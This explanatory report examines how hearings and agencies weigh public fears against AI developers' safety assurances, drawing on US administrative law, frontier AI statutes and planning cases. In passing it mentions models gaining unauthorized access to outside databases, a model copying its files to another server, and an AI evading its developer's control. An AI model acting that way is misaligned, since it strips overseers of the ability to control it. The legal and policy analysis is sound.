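# Weighing public concern against developer safety assurances in AI regulatory hearings

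## Who speaks at a hearing on AI risk, and what is decided there?

On 5 October 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify AI's worst-case risk. According to the Associated Press report *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026), Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know" and added that no chance of catastrophe was acceptable, whether 1% or 20%. Menin called the reply flippant.

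A hearing is a session at which a public body takes evidence or opinion before deciding whether or how to act. The body may be an agency, a permitting commission or a legislative committee, all of which are called "decision-makers" here. At a hearing on AI, the decision-maker usually receives both public concern and safety assurances, which are hard to compare. Public concern is worry about a risk from people without professional expertise in it. A safety assurance is a developer's claim that its system is acceptably safe, along with any design description, test result or operating record offered in support. Public concern can be well founded even without measurements, while an assurance can include many measurements, mostly made by the company that wants to sell the system. How much weight each should get depends first on what the decision-maker has to decide.

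### Permits, rules and inquiries

In a permit proceeding, one company asks a commission for permission to do a particular thing in a particular place, and the commission agrees, refuses, or agrees with conditions. The applicant and anyone who formally opposes it are the parties. Other people can usually send in comments or speak for a minute or two, but they cannot question anyone. If the commission holds a trial-type hearing, witnesses testify under oath and the opposing party cross-examines them, but many permits are decided without one. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers, approved round-the-clock paid robotaxi service in San Francisco based on written filings and public comment, without a trial-type hearing. The decision in a permit proceeding is an order that binds that one company, and the losing side can ask a court to review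 it.

An agency rulemaking sets requirements for a whole class of companies. In the United States, the agency publishes a proposal, and any person or organization may file a written comment. Some agencies also hold a public meeting, where speakers usually take no oath and face no cross-examination. The agency must consider the relevant comments before it issues the final rule, which has the force of law.

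A request for comments looks much the same to the person commenting, but it commits the agency to nothing. It can still influence legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict frontier AI bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. They published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in March 2025, received outside feedback, and released the final version in June. The report did not endorse any bill. Newsom signed a new law that September, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traces the law's basic approach to the academics' advice.

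A committee holds a legislative inquiry to help it decide whether to legislate, not to rule on any particular system, and it chooses its own witnesses. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote the background paper *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) for a hearing whose stated purpose was to understand the technologies, gauge the size of their risks and explore ways to reduce them. At a hearing of the New York State Senate (2026), the chair put labor representatives on the first panel because her committee regarded workers as essential partners in shaping AI. A New York council hearing in October 2024, indexed by citymeetings.nyc (2024), took testimony from a city technology office, industry, civil liberties groups and the public.

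The committee generally decides whether witnesses swear an oath. Its members ask the questions, though they may not know enough to press a technical answer, and no opposing party gets to question the witnesses. In New York in October 2026, the company witnesses testified under oath, and three of the four companies agreed to come only after the council threatened subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). An oath exposes a witness to punishment for lying about what the company has tested. It does much less to deter unreliable forecasts, because an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not a crime. Afterwards the committee may produce a bill, a report or nothing at all, and its members don't have to give the witnesses a reasoned reply.

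### The witnesses

Members of the public express worry and sometimes describe direct experience of a system on their street or in their job. They also disagree with each other. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% called themselves worried about generative AI and 17% pessimistic, while 27% called themselves optimistic and 11% excited. Negative views were modestly more common than positive ones, at 48% to 38%.

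It is a mistake to group affected public bodies, such as fire departments and transit agencies, with the general public. A fire department has dispatch logs, and its officers know from their work how long an engine can wait behind a stalled car. Its objection is a different type of evidence from a resident's unease, even when both support the same conclusion.

Developers choose who represents them at a hearing. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff to the New York hearing, while Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities. Most of the answers about safety testing therefore came from people who presumably had not done the testing.

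Insiders are current or former employees of a developer. They have professional knowledge, some of it from inside the company, and former employees no longer have a product to defend, so insider testimony counts as neither public concern nor a safety assurance. But insiders may have a quarrel with the employer, and they often cannot bring the documents that would support their account.

Independent experts include academics, auditors and outside evaluators, but the field is so small that their independence is a matter of degree. The Carnegie report discloses that two of its contributors have since gone to work for developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for Anthropic and Dean Ball for OpenAI. These moves don't make their earlier work unreliable, but a committee will find few experts with no past or future tie to the industry.

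"The public against the developer" is a poor description of most hearings. The most alarming testimony in New York came from people who had worked at the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that their advanced products need regulation, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), and OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In San Francisco, the city's own agencies were among the main objectors to robotaxis, and some disabled residents spoke in favour of them. A decision-maker who expects only two sides may discount an engineer's account of an internal test, or a fire chief's testimony, as public anxiety.

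### The basic terms

An invented case illustrates three legal terms. A company applies to run driverless taxis overnight, and the fire department objects that the cars block its engines.

The *record* is the evidence and comments formally before the decision-maker, and a court reviewing the decision will judge it on that material. A fire department's dispatch log is in the record if the department files it, but a video of a blocked fire engine that nobody filed is generally outside it, even if thousands of people have watched it online.

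The *standard of evidence* is how strong the support for a finding must be before the decision-maker may rely on it. One unconfirmed report from a dispatcher might justify asking the company a question, but it would not be enough to find that the cars delay engines every week if findings must be more likely true than false.

The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply the evidence, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the log is incomplete and the company has driven too few miles at night for anyone to estimate how often its cars block a fire engine. On that same evidence, the cars stay off the road if the company has to show that the service is safe, but they run if the department has to show that it is dangerous.

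The other two terms come from AI policy. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change quickly. A California Assembly committee paper from May 2025 gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. A year later, the models that worried officials in Washington were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Statutes need a fixed threshold, so they use computing power as a stand-in for capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

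A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass deaths or loss of human control over AI systems. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and Lawfare lists the ways that harm must come about: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks without sufficient human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The term covers a model that helps someone make a pathogen capable of killing thousands, but not a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, even in large numbers.

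In its paper, the Assembly committee called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for now but granted that the consequences could be existential. Eighteen months later, Ziosi described once-hypothetical risks as documented, citing models that had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Those incidents make the route to a catastrophe more credible, but they were computer intrusions, and nobody has a count of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

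### Why developers hold most of the information

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else because they build them, test them and often use them internally before release. Outsiders generally lack the information that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers hand over on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covers code, training data, architectural details and model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it does. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in the industry about data acquisition, safety practices, pre-deployment testing and effects after release.

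It matters who runs the test. The Assembly committee's paper describes a sepsis-prediction tool that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. The tool had shown high accuracy in internal testing, but a study published in 2021 found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Researchers could check that tool against patients' outcomes, whereas outsiders can see only what the developer allows of an unreleased frontier model.

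SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrows the gap somewhat. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All of these documents come from the developers. Ziosi says the law trusts companies with the expertise to manage the risk and empowers government to verify their claims. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney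 general's suspicions.

The drafting history supports ARI's reading. According to CSIS, lawmakers added a requirement in July 2025 that developers hire a third-party evaluator, then removed it, so under the final text developers only have to disclose whether they used one. A developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and for them a single penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

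A developer can also hold the relevant information without knowing the answer. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and Dwyer's "I don't know" may simply have been accurate. A subpoena, a disclosure rule or an insider can help a decision-maker get facts that the developer has and hasn't shared, but calling more witnesses will not produce facts that nobody has.

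### Does anyone hold licensing hearings for frontier models?

As of late 2026, the United States does not require AI developers to win a permit at a hearing before releasing a model. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and none of the three requires a permit. The federal scheme of June 2026, under which companies give the government access to models before release, is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the largest models but does not require a permit hearing. China comes closer to requiring a permit. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots there have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, but officials appear to handle this as an administrative filing without a public hearing.

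Washington briefly exercised something like a licensing power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, whose own staff included foreign nationals, switched both models off for every customer. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the trick was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to terms much like permit conditions. The company would look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

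Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the government's hold on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that same month as a sign that the policy reached beyond one company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also called the policy a licensing regime, but objected that it had no formal tests and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The term "licensing" seems to fit the policy's effect but to overstate how formal the procedure was. Gold describes regular conversations between Anthropic and officials, but no public hearing. A commission deciding a contested permit could have let other parties see Amazon's finding and question Anthropic's answer to it.

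Several proposals would create a formal power of this type. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make deployment conditional on taking part in a federal testing program. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one of the bill's two authors was still rewriting it. The New York City Council is considering requiring third-party approval for AI systems in the city.

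## What does the law require decision-makers to do with each kind of testimony?

If Congress gave a federal agency the power to license frontier models, the agency would work under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 unless Congress wrote in an exception. The Act, which sets default procedures for almost all federal agencies, sorts proceedings by type, and the type largely determines how much an unsupported fear or assurance can influence the decision. It does not rank worried citizens above or below companies. States and cities have their own statutes, but much the same questions arise under them. The commission that approved the San Francisco robotaxis, for example, acted under California law.

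### Comments on a proposed rule

Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) governs the comment procedure for ordinary rules. It lets interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments", so a commenter can offer views without data or expertise. The agency must consider the comments and issue a concise general statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule.

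Federal courts have inferred a duty to respond to comments, though Section 553 does not expressly state one. They reasoned that a judge can hardly tell whether an agency considered a comment it never mentions. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if, were it true, the agency might have to change the rule. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington said agencies need not answer purely speculative comments that give no factual or policy basis. An agency may therefore have less of a legal duty to answer ten thousand identical letters of alarm than one page from a resident who has found a gap in its proposed test.

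The duty also has large exceptions. Section 553 exempts military and foreign affairs functions, government contracts and general statements of policy, and an agency can skip the comment period if it finds good cause. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from both the comment procedure and the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review. The Commerce Department probably relied on that statute when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026. If it did, nobody had a right to comment first. Anyone may petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, but agencies can refuse, and courts seldom overturn the refusal.

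### Formal hearings and the burden of proof

When a statute requires an agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing, Section 556 applies and the agency holds a trial-type hearing. According to the National Archives text, the presiding officer can issue subpoenas that other law authorizes, and a party is entitled to any cross-examination needed for a full disclosure of the facts. If the agency takes official notice of a fact outside the record, a party can ask for the chance to rebut it.

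For an initial licence, however, the agency may take all the evidence in writing as long as this does not prejudice any party. An AI model could therefore receive its first licence after a "formal" hearing at which nobody questioned an engineer aloud. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts generally may not impose procedures beyond those in the statutes, so a court could not ordinarily require oral questioning.

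Section 556(d) puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a rule or order, unless a statute provides otherwise. In *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court read this as a burden of persuasion, so the proponent loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The decision ended the Labor Department's practice of giving the benefit of the doubt to miners and others who claimed compensation. An agency in a formal hearing normally has to decide whether a fact is more likely true than not.

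The proponent is the party that wants the order. A developer that applies for a licence must show that it meets the conditions for one. If the agency later wants to suspend that licence, the agency is the proponent. The same inconclusive test results could therefore keep a new model off the market but be too weak to remove an identical model already on it. Under a suspension power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the government bears the burden of proof in any formal hearing unless the bill's drafters shift it.

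### What courts demand of the decision

Section 706, in the United States Code's *Scope of review* (2011), lists the grounds on which judges set aside an agency's decision. After a formal hearing, the agency's findings need "substantial evidence", which means as much as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate and can be less than a judge would need to be persuaded. The agency decides whether the system is more likely than not to meet the legal standard, and a reviewing court checks only whether a reasonable agency could have reached that conclusion. For most other decisions, including ordinary rules, the test is whether the agency's action was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful.

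The leading case on arbitrariness is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of these belts could be detached and left that way. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict a meaningful safety benefit and withdrew the whole requirement, and insurers sued.

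All nine justices found NHTSA's withdrawal of the rule arbitrary because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. They held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its decision satisfactorily, with a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A decision is arbitrary if the agency ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. Five justices also rejected NHTSA's reasoning on seat belts. They accepted that serious uncertainty can justify dropping a rule, even without direct evidence for the agency's conclusion, but held that the agency could not merely cite "substantial uncertainty". It had to explain the evidence it had and, generally, why it was acting before looking for more.

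The case also shows that a regulator may accept a company's safety assurance but, once it has done so on the record, needs reasons to reverse itself. NHTSA first approved detachable belts at a manufacturer's request, after receiving assurances that the feature would not compromise safety, but by 1981 it had concluded that the feature defeated the purpose. In 1978 General Motors assured the agency that a non-detachable belt with an emergency release was as safe as one with a buckle, and NHTSA accepted that too. The Supreme Court held that the agency could change its mind about the non-detachable belt but had to explain why.

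The justices also did not require NHTSA to accept test results without question. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA objected that the cars in the surveys would not start with the belt undone and that their buyers were unusual. The Court left that judgement to the agency's expertise. An AI regulator that doubts whether laboratory results will carry over to deployment would be in a similar legal position, provided it can identify the differences between the two settings.

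The Supreme Court reviewed a prediction that nobody could test in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), decided eighteen days before *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment once workers had sealed the repository. The commission admitted that water might get in after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging. It called the evidence for finding a suitable site "tentative but favorable". To compensate for possible optimism, it also assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before sealing.

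The justices upheld the assumption 8–0. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. This is probably the closest American precedent for a decision on catastrophic AI risk. It protected an agency that went ahead despite uncertainty, and the same reasoning ought to protect one that refuses. But the precedent applies narrowly, because the commission had disclosed the uncertainties and used the assumption for a limited purpose, and no party seriously disputed that the assumption was likely to hold. O'Connor also stressed that Congress, the agencies it empowers, state legislatures and ultimately the populace should decide whether to rely on nuclear power at all.

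The Supreme Court (2024) was stricter in *Ohio v. EPA*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had designed one plan to cut ozone-forming pollution from 23 states, choosing the required controls by their cost-effectiveness across all of them. Commenters warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out. The EPA added a clause saying the plan would continue for the remaining states, but didn't explain why the same controls would still be cost-effective. By the time the case reached the Court, litigation had removed 12 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions the plan targeted. Five justices reasoned that the EPA had shown it knew of the concern by adding the clause, but that "awareness is not itself an explanation", and they put the plan on hold.

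The extent of that duty is disputed. Fortin, writing on *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, complains that the Court blocked the rule over one oblique reference within a comment. The majority cited several comments, from state agencies and industry groups, and held that the EPA did not have to address every possible combination of states. The Court was also making a preliminary ruling on who was likely to win, under a Clean Air Act provision worded like section 706. Still, a cautious agency lawyer will now advise answering any comment that identifies an assumption on which the rule depends. This helps a developer with a legal department at least as much as a worried citizen who can find such an assumption.

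The day after *Ohio*, the Supreme Court changed four decades of practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the *Chevron* doctrine had required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. The Court did not change the deference that section 706 gives agencies on facts and policy. It also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion, for instance by using the word "appropriate" or "reasonable".

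Suppose a statute let an agency block any AI model that poses an "unreasonable risk to the public". A court would decide for itself whether "risk" includes harm from copies that users have modified. The agency would still be mainly responsible for deciding whether a particular model poses such a risk and for evaluating the developer's tests. *Loper Bright* therefore affects which fears an agency can legally act on more than how it weighs the evidence for them.

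### Public fear in American cases

A person who says "this frightens me" may be offering evidence that the thing is dangerous or claiming that the fear is itself an injury. American courts have mostly been unreceptive to both, for different reasons.

The injury argument failed in the Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). After the 1979 accident at one of the two Three Mile Island reactors, the NRC ordered the other to stay shut until it determined whether the plant could run safely. Harrisburg-area residents argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm and damage the stability and cohesion of their communities. According to the Court, the NRC decided not to take evidence on these claims.

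The residents relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major actions. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. According to the summary by ELR, a law reporter, the Court found that Congress had chosen to protect health by protecting the physical environment, so an effect counts only if it has a reasonably close causal relationship to a physical change. Justice Rehnquist accepted that health includes psychological health. But the harm here came from people's perception of a risk, and he did not consider the risk of an accident a change in the physical environment. He said people who disagreed with the policy should seek to change it through the political process. The ruling concerned only this statute, so Congress could pass another that requires an agency to consider distress. The residents could also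 still argue that the reactor was unsafe.

*State Farm* dealt with fear in a third way, as a prediction of how people will behave. NHTSA had resisted belts that owners could not detach partly because of a "widespread, latent and irrational fear" of being trapped after a crash. The majority did not forbid the agency to consider an irrational fear, which might turn people against seatbelts. It objected that NHTSA had treated one belt design like the deeply unpopular ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up, without explaining why people would react the same way to a belt that let the car start normally.

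Disputes over mobile phone masts have produced a line of cases about fear as evidence, because Congress limited how local governments may use it. Under 47 U.S.C. 332(c)(7), a council that refuses a mast must do so in writing and support the refusal with substantial evidence in a written record. It may not regulate a mast because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions comply with federal limits. Courts have applied this restriction to residents' fears for their health, so testimony about fear of cancer cannot lawfully support refusing a compliant mast, even if every speaker at a meeting gives it.

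Councils have looked for other reasons to refuse cell towers. In *Cellular Telephone Co. v. Town of Oyster Bay* (1999), a New York town defended its refusals on grounds of appearance and property values. The federal appeals court ruled against the town because it found only a few generalized complaints about appearance and concluded that much of the worry about house prices came from worry about health. In *AT&T Wireless PCS v. City Council of Virginia Beach* (1998), another appeals court upheld a refusal after strong opposition from residents, mostly over how the towers would look. It reasoned that elected councillors could reasonably treat their constituents' views as substantial evidence, even against a company's experts. The two decisions are hard to reconcile on how specific residents' objections must be. The Supreme Court did not settle that point in *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell*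 (2015), but it held that a council must give reasons clear enough for a court to review.

Masts are a special case because Congress could refer to a measurable emission limit. No comparable limit exists for loss of control over an AI model, and if Congress adopted a weak one, a similar statute could exclude both well-founded and unfounded testimony.

In nuclear licensing, the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* puts the burden on the applicant unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. But an objector must first get an issue admitted, which is difficult. Section 2.309, as it stood in 2025, required a would-be party to show a stake in the case and state a specific issue that was within the scope of the proceeding and material to the agency's findings. The objector also had to supply supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources, and identify a genuine dispute with particular parts of the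 application.

"I am afraid of a meltdown" fails the NRC's test for admitting an issue to a hearing. An objector might get an issue admitted by citing the page on which the applicant estimates flood levels and attaching a hydrologist's report that gives higher ones. Someone without such evidence may be allowed to make a short statement of position, which the rules do not treat as evidence. The NRC's staff still review the application, but without an admitted issue no opponent can challenge the company's case at a hearing. The applicant's burden of proof therefore protects the public much less than it appears to, because an objector needs technical evidence before the applicant has to meet that burden against them.

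### England and Wales, New South Wales and the European Union

English and Welsh planning law gives public fear a larger role. *Gateshead Metropolitan Borough Council v. Secretary of State for the Environment* (1994) concerned a proposed clinical waste incinerator. An inspector had advised against it, partly because of local anxiety about emissions, but the minister approved it because a separate pollution regulator would control the emissions. The Court of Appeal upheld the approval. Lord Justice Glidewell called public concern a material consideration, which the decision-maker must take into account. But he said unjustified concern could not be conclusive, because otherwise hardly any industrial development would get permission.

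*Newport County Borough Council v. Secretary of State for Wales* (1997) went further. A council had refused permission for a chemical waste plant, lost the appeal and been ordered to pay the company's costs for behaving unreasonably. The order rested on the view that a fear without an objective basis could never be a valid ground for refusal. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong in law and that such fears can be a good reason, though perhaps rarely. A planner in England or Wales may therefore give some weight to a fear she believes is mistaken, usually because of how it would affect people's lives and their use of the land.

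The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales was stricter in *Telstra v. Hornsby Shire Council* (2006). The council had refused to let Telstra put a mobile phone base station in a Sydney suburb after residents objected that the station's emissions might harm them. Chief Justice Preston allowed the company's appeal. The residents had invoked the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty about a serious threat is no reason to postpone protective measures. He held that the principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about that damage. If both conditions hold, the burden shifts to the developer to show that the threat does not exist or is negligible.

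Telstra's expected emissions were far below the Australian safety standard, so Preston found no such threat, and the burden of proof never shifted to Telstra. He also gave little weight to the argument that fear reduced amenity (the pleasantness of living in a place), because he wanted evidence that a court could assess objectively. Objectors in New South Wales therefore need some proof of a threat before the developer has to disprove it. This rule is closer to the NRC's threshold than to the English approach.

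In the European Union, the main authority is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (Case T-13/99, 2002). Farmers were feeding animals virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic, to speed their growth. The Council, made up of national ministers, withdrew the drug's authorization because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk, and Pfizer argued that the ministers had acted on speculation.

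The Court of First Instance upheld the ban that Pfizer had challenged, finding enough support for it in the laboratory and field evidence. It held that a public body cannot base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical risk, founded on scientifically unverified conjecture. The available scientific data must adequately back up the risk, but they need not prove it conclusively. The Council could also depart from its scientific committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. In EU law, a fear therefore needs some scientific support, but a plausible mechanism and some preliminary data can be enough.

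### Legislators can act on concern alone

American legislators face no comparable standard. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to Congress, state legislatures or city councils when they make laws. In the history behind *State Farm*, for example, carmakers responded to the 1970s rules by fitting ignition interlocks. Drivers hated them, and in 1974 Congress prohibited any safety standard that required or permitted them. Unlike an agency making the same change, Congress did not have to explain how it would affect deaths and injuries.

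Courts review statutes against the Constitution, but the standard for ordinary economic regulation is easy to meet. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A law stands if a judge can conceive of a rational reason for it, even if the legislators did not have that reason in mind. A state ban on a category of AI system, passed because voters were frightened, would probably survive this test, although the developer might still argue that the ban conflicted with federal law or unduly burdened interstate commerce.

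Courts apply a stricter test when a law restricts speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because the state's studies did not show that the games caused aggression. But even a law that burdens speech can rest on a forecast. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a statute that barred the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent sold it. The Court accepted that Congress could act on a reasonable inference that China might obtain Americans' data through the app, even if China had not yet done so. A law that restricts what a chatbot may say would probably face closer scrutiny than one that requires a developer to secure its servers.

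Fear of particular people raises a separate constitutional issue. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, then refused to grant it, partly because neighbours were hostile and afraid. The Supreme Court held that negative attitudes and unsubstantiated fear could not justify treating the home differently from similar buildings. The Court objected to using fear as a ground for discriminating against people, so its objection does not extend to fear of a machine.

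Councils and legislatures also lose their freedom when they decide an individual application rather than legislate. The councils in the mast cases were elected, but they still had to give reasons and support them with evidence because a statute required this for the decision. If the New York City Council created an approval scheme for AI systems and kept the final vote, testimony that was ample for passing the scheme might not be enough to refuse an applicant under it.

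### One fear and one assurance in three forums

Imagine that a resident writes "I fear this system could escape control", and the developer replies "our tests found no such behaviour".

Suppose Congress has created a licence for frontier models, with a formal hearing and an admission rule like the NRC's. The statute allows a licence only if the agency finds that the model will stay under its operator's control in the proposed use. The resident's sentence goes into the file as a statement of position, and the presiding officer cannot treat it as evidence. The resident then reads the application and notices that the developer tested the model without internet access but wants to deploy it with access. She points this out and attaches an outside laboratory's report that a similar model copied its files to another server. If she has a sufficient stake in the case, she has now raised a specific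 dispute that the agency must resolve.

The developer's sentence isn't worth much by itself either. It would be true even if the company had run only three tests, or if its tests could not have detected an escape. Because the company wants the licence, it has to supply the number of trials, the conditions and the method of detection. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the agency should refuse the licence, and it does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The reason it gives matters a good deal. On the same record, a court would probably uphold the refusal if the agency's reason was that the tests left out internet access, but overturn it if the reason was that residents are afraid. If the agency grants the licence and explains why it found the tests adequate, the resident will have trouble persuading a court that no reasonable agency could have reached that conclusion.

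Now suppose the agency begins a rulemaking to require every developer of a frontier model to test for escape before release. The resident can file her sentence as a comment without showing any stake or expertise. The agency must consider it but probably doesn't have to respond to it specifically. If she adds that the proposed test would miss an escape by a model that gains internet access after release, she has challenged an assumption behind the rule, and after *Ohio* the agency would be unwise to ignore her.

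The developer also files its safety assurance and argues that the rule is unnecessary. If it attaches the test reports, the comment is significant and the agency must respond to it. The agency could reply that one company's results don't show how other companies' models will behave, or that the tests were too short. A court would then give that judgment considerable deference under *Baltimore Gas*. The agency could not merely say that the risk is uncertain, as NHTSA did with seatbelts. Nor could it rely on public alarm alone, unless the governing statute made public confidence a relevant consideration.

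After hearing from the resident and the developer, members of a state legislative committee may believe the resident and vote to ban the most capable models, believe the developer and do nothing, or disbelieve both and act for some other reason. They don't have to explain their choice to either witness, and a court reviewing an ordinary safety law would not decide which witness had better evidence. The members could also write the burden of proof into the statute, by requiring developers to prove that a model will stay under control or requiring the state to prove that it won't. The agency would then have to decide cases on those terms.

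## What can public concern show about a risk?

Suppose a city is deciding whether to let an AI system answer emergency calls, and a resident submits this comment: "It will send ambulances to the wrong address. During last month's trial it hung up on my mother. No machine should decide who gets help first. And the company said the old version was safe too." Each of the four sentences makes a different kind of claim and needs different support, so filing the whole comment under "opposed" would hide those differences.

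The resident's concern about wrong addresses is a factual prediction. The resident could support it with the error rate in the trial, results from another city, or a plausible mechanism, such as two streets with the same name. Experts have authority over predictions when they have data or a tested model, but without either, their forecasts are partly guesswork too.

A resident's report of a dropped call is a first-hand observation, like San Francisco residents' accounts of stalled robotaxis. A call log or recording would support it. An engineer has no special authority on whether the line went dead, though she probably knows more than the resident about why. One dropped call would refute a claim that the system never drops calls, but the city can learn almost nothing from it about how often calls drop.

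"No machine should decide who gets help first" is a judgment about which risks are acceptable, and no measurement could confirm it. The resident can support it by giving reasons, by showing that she would still hold it if it meant slower answers or higher taxes, or by showing that many people share it. Experts can tell her what the consequences of her preference would be. They have no special authority over whether to accept those consequences, because a failure rate does not determine how many failures are acceptable in exchange for a faster service.

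Her last sentence expresses distrust of an institution. That distrust could be checked by comparing the company's earlier assurance with how the old version actually performed. Expertise in speech recognition is little help in judging a company's honesty, and the company's own experts are among the people she distrusts. Even well-founded distrust doesn't show that the new system is dangerous, since an unreliable company can make a safe product. But it does give the city a reason to ask for the call logs instead of relying on the company's summary of them.

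### The psychology of perceived risk

In the late 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using economic data to find out which risks society accepts. He reasoned that if people have put up with a certain death rate from an activity for years, that rate is roughly acceptable given the benefits. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues tried asking people instead.

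*How safe is safe enough?* reports a study in which 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and members' husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, handguns, surgery and nuclear power. Some participants rated the benefits to society and others the risk of dying, giving 10 to the lowest item on their list and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high and, if so, how many times safer the activity would have to be to be acceptable. According to the abstract, participants generally considered current risks unacceptably high, and their ratings of risk had little systematic relationship to their ratings of benefit. Both findings raise doubts about Starr's method, which assumes that people have accepted the risks they live with.

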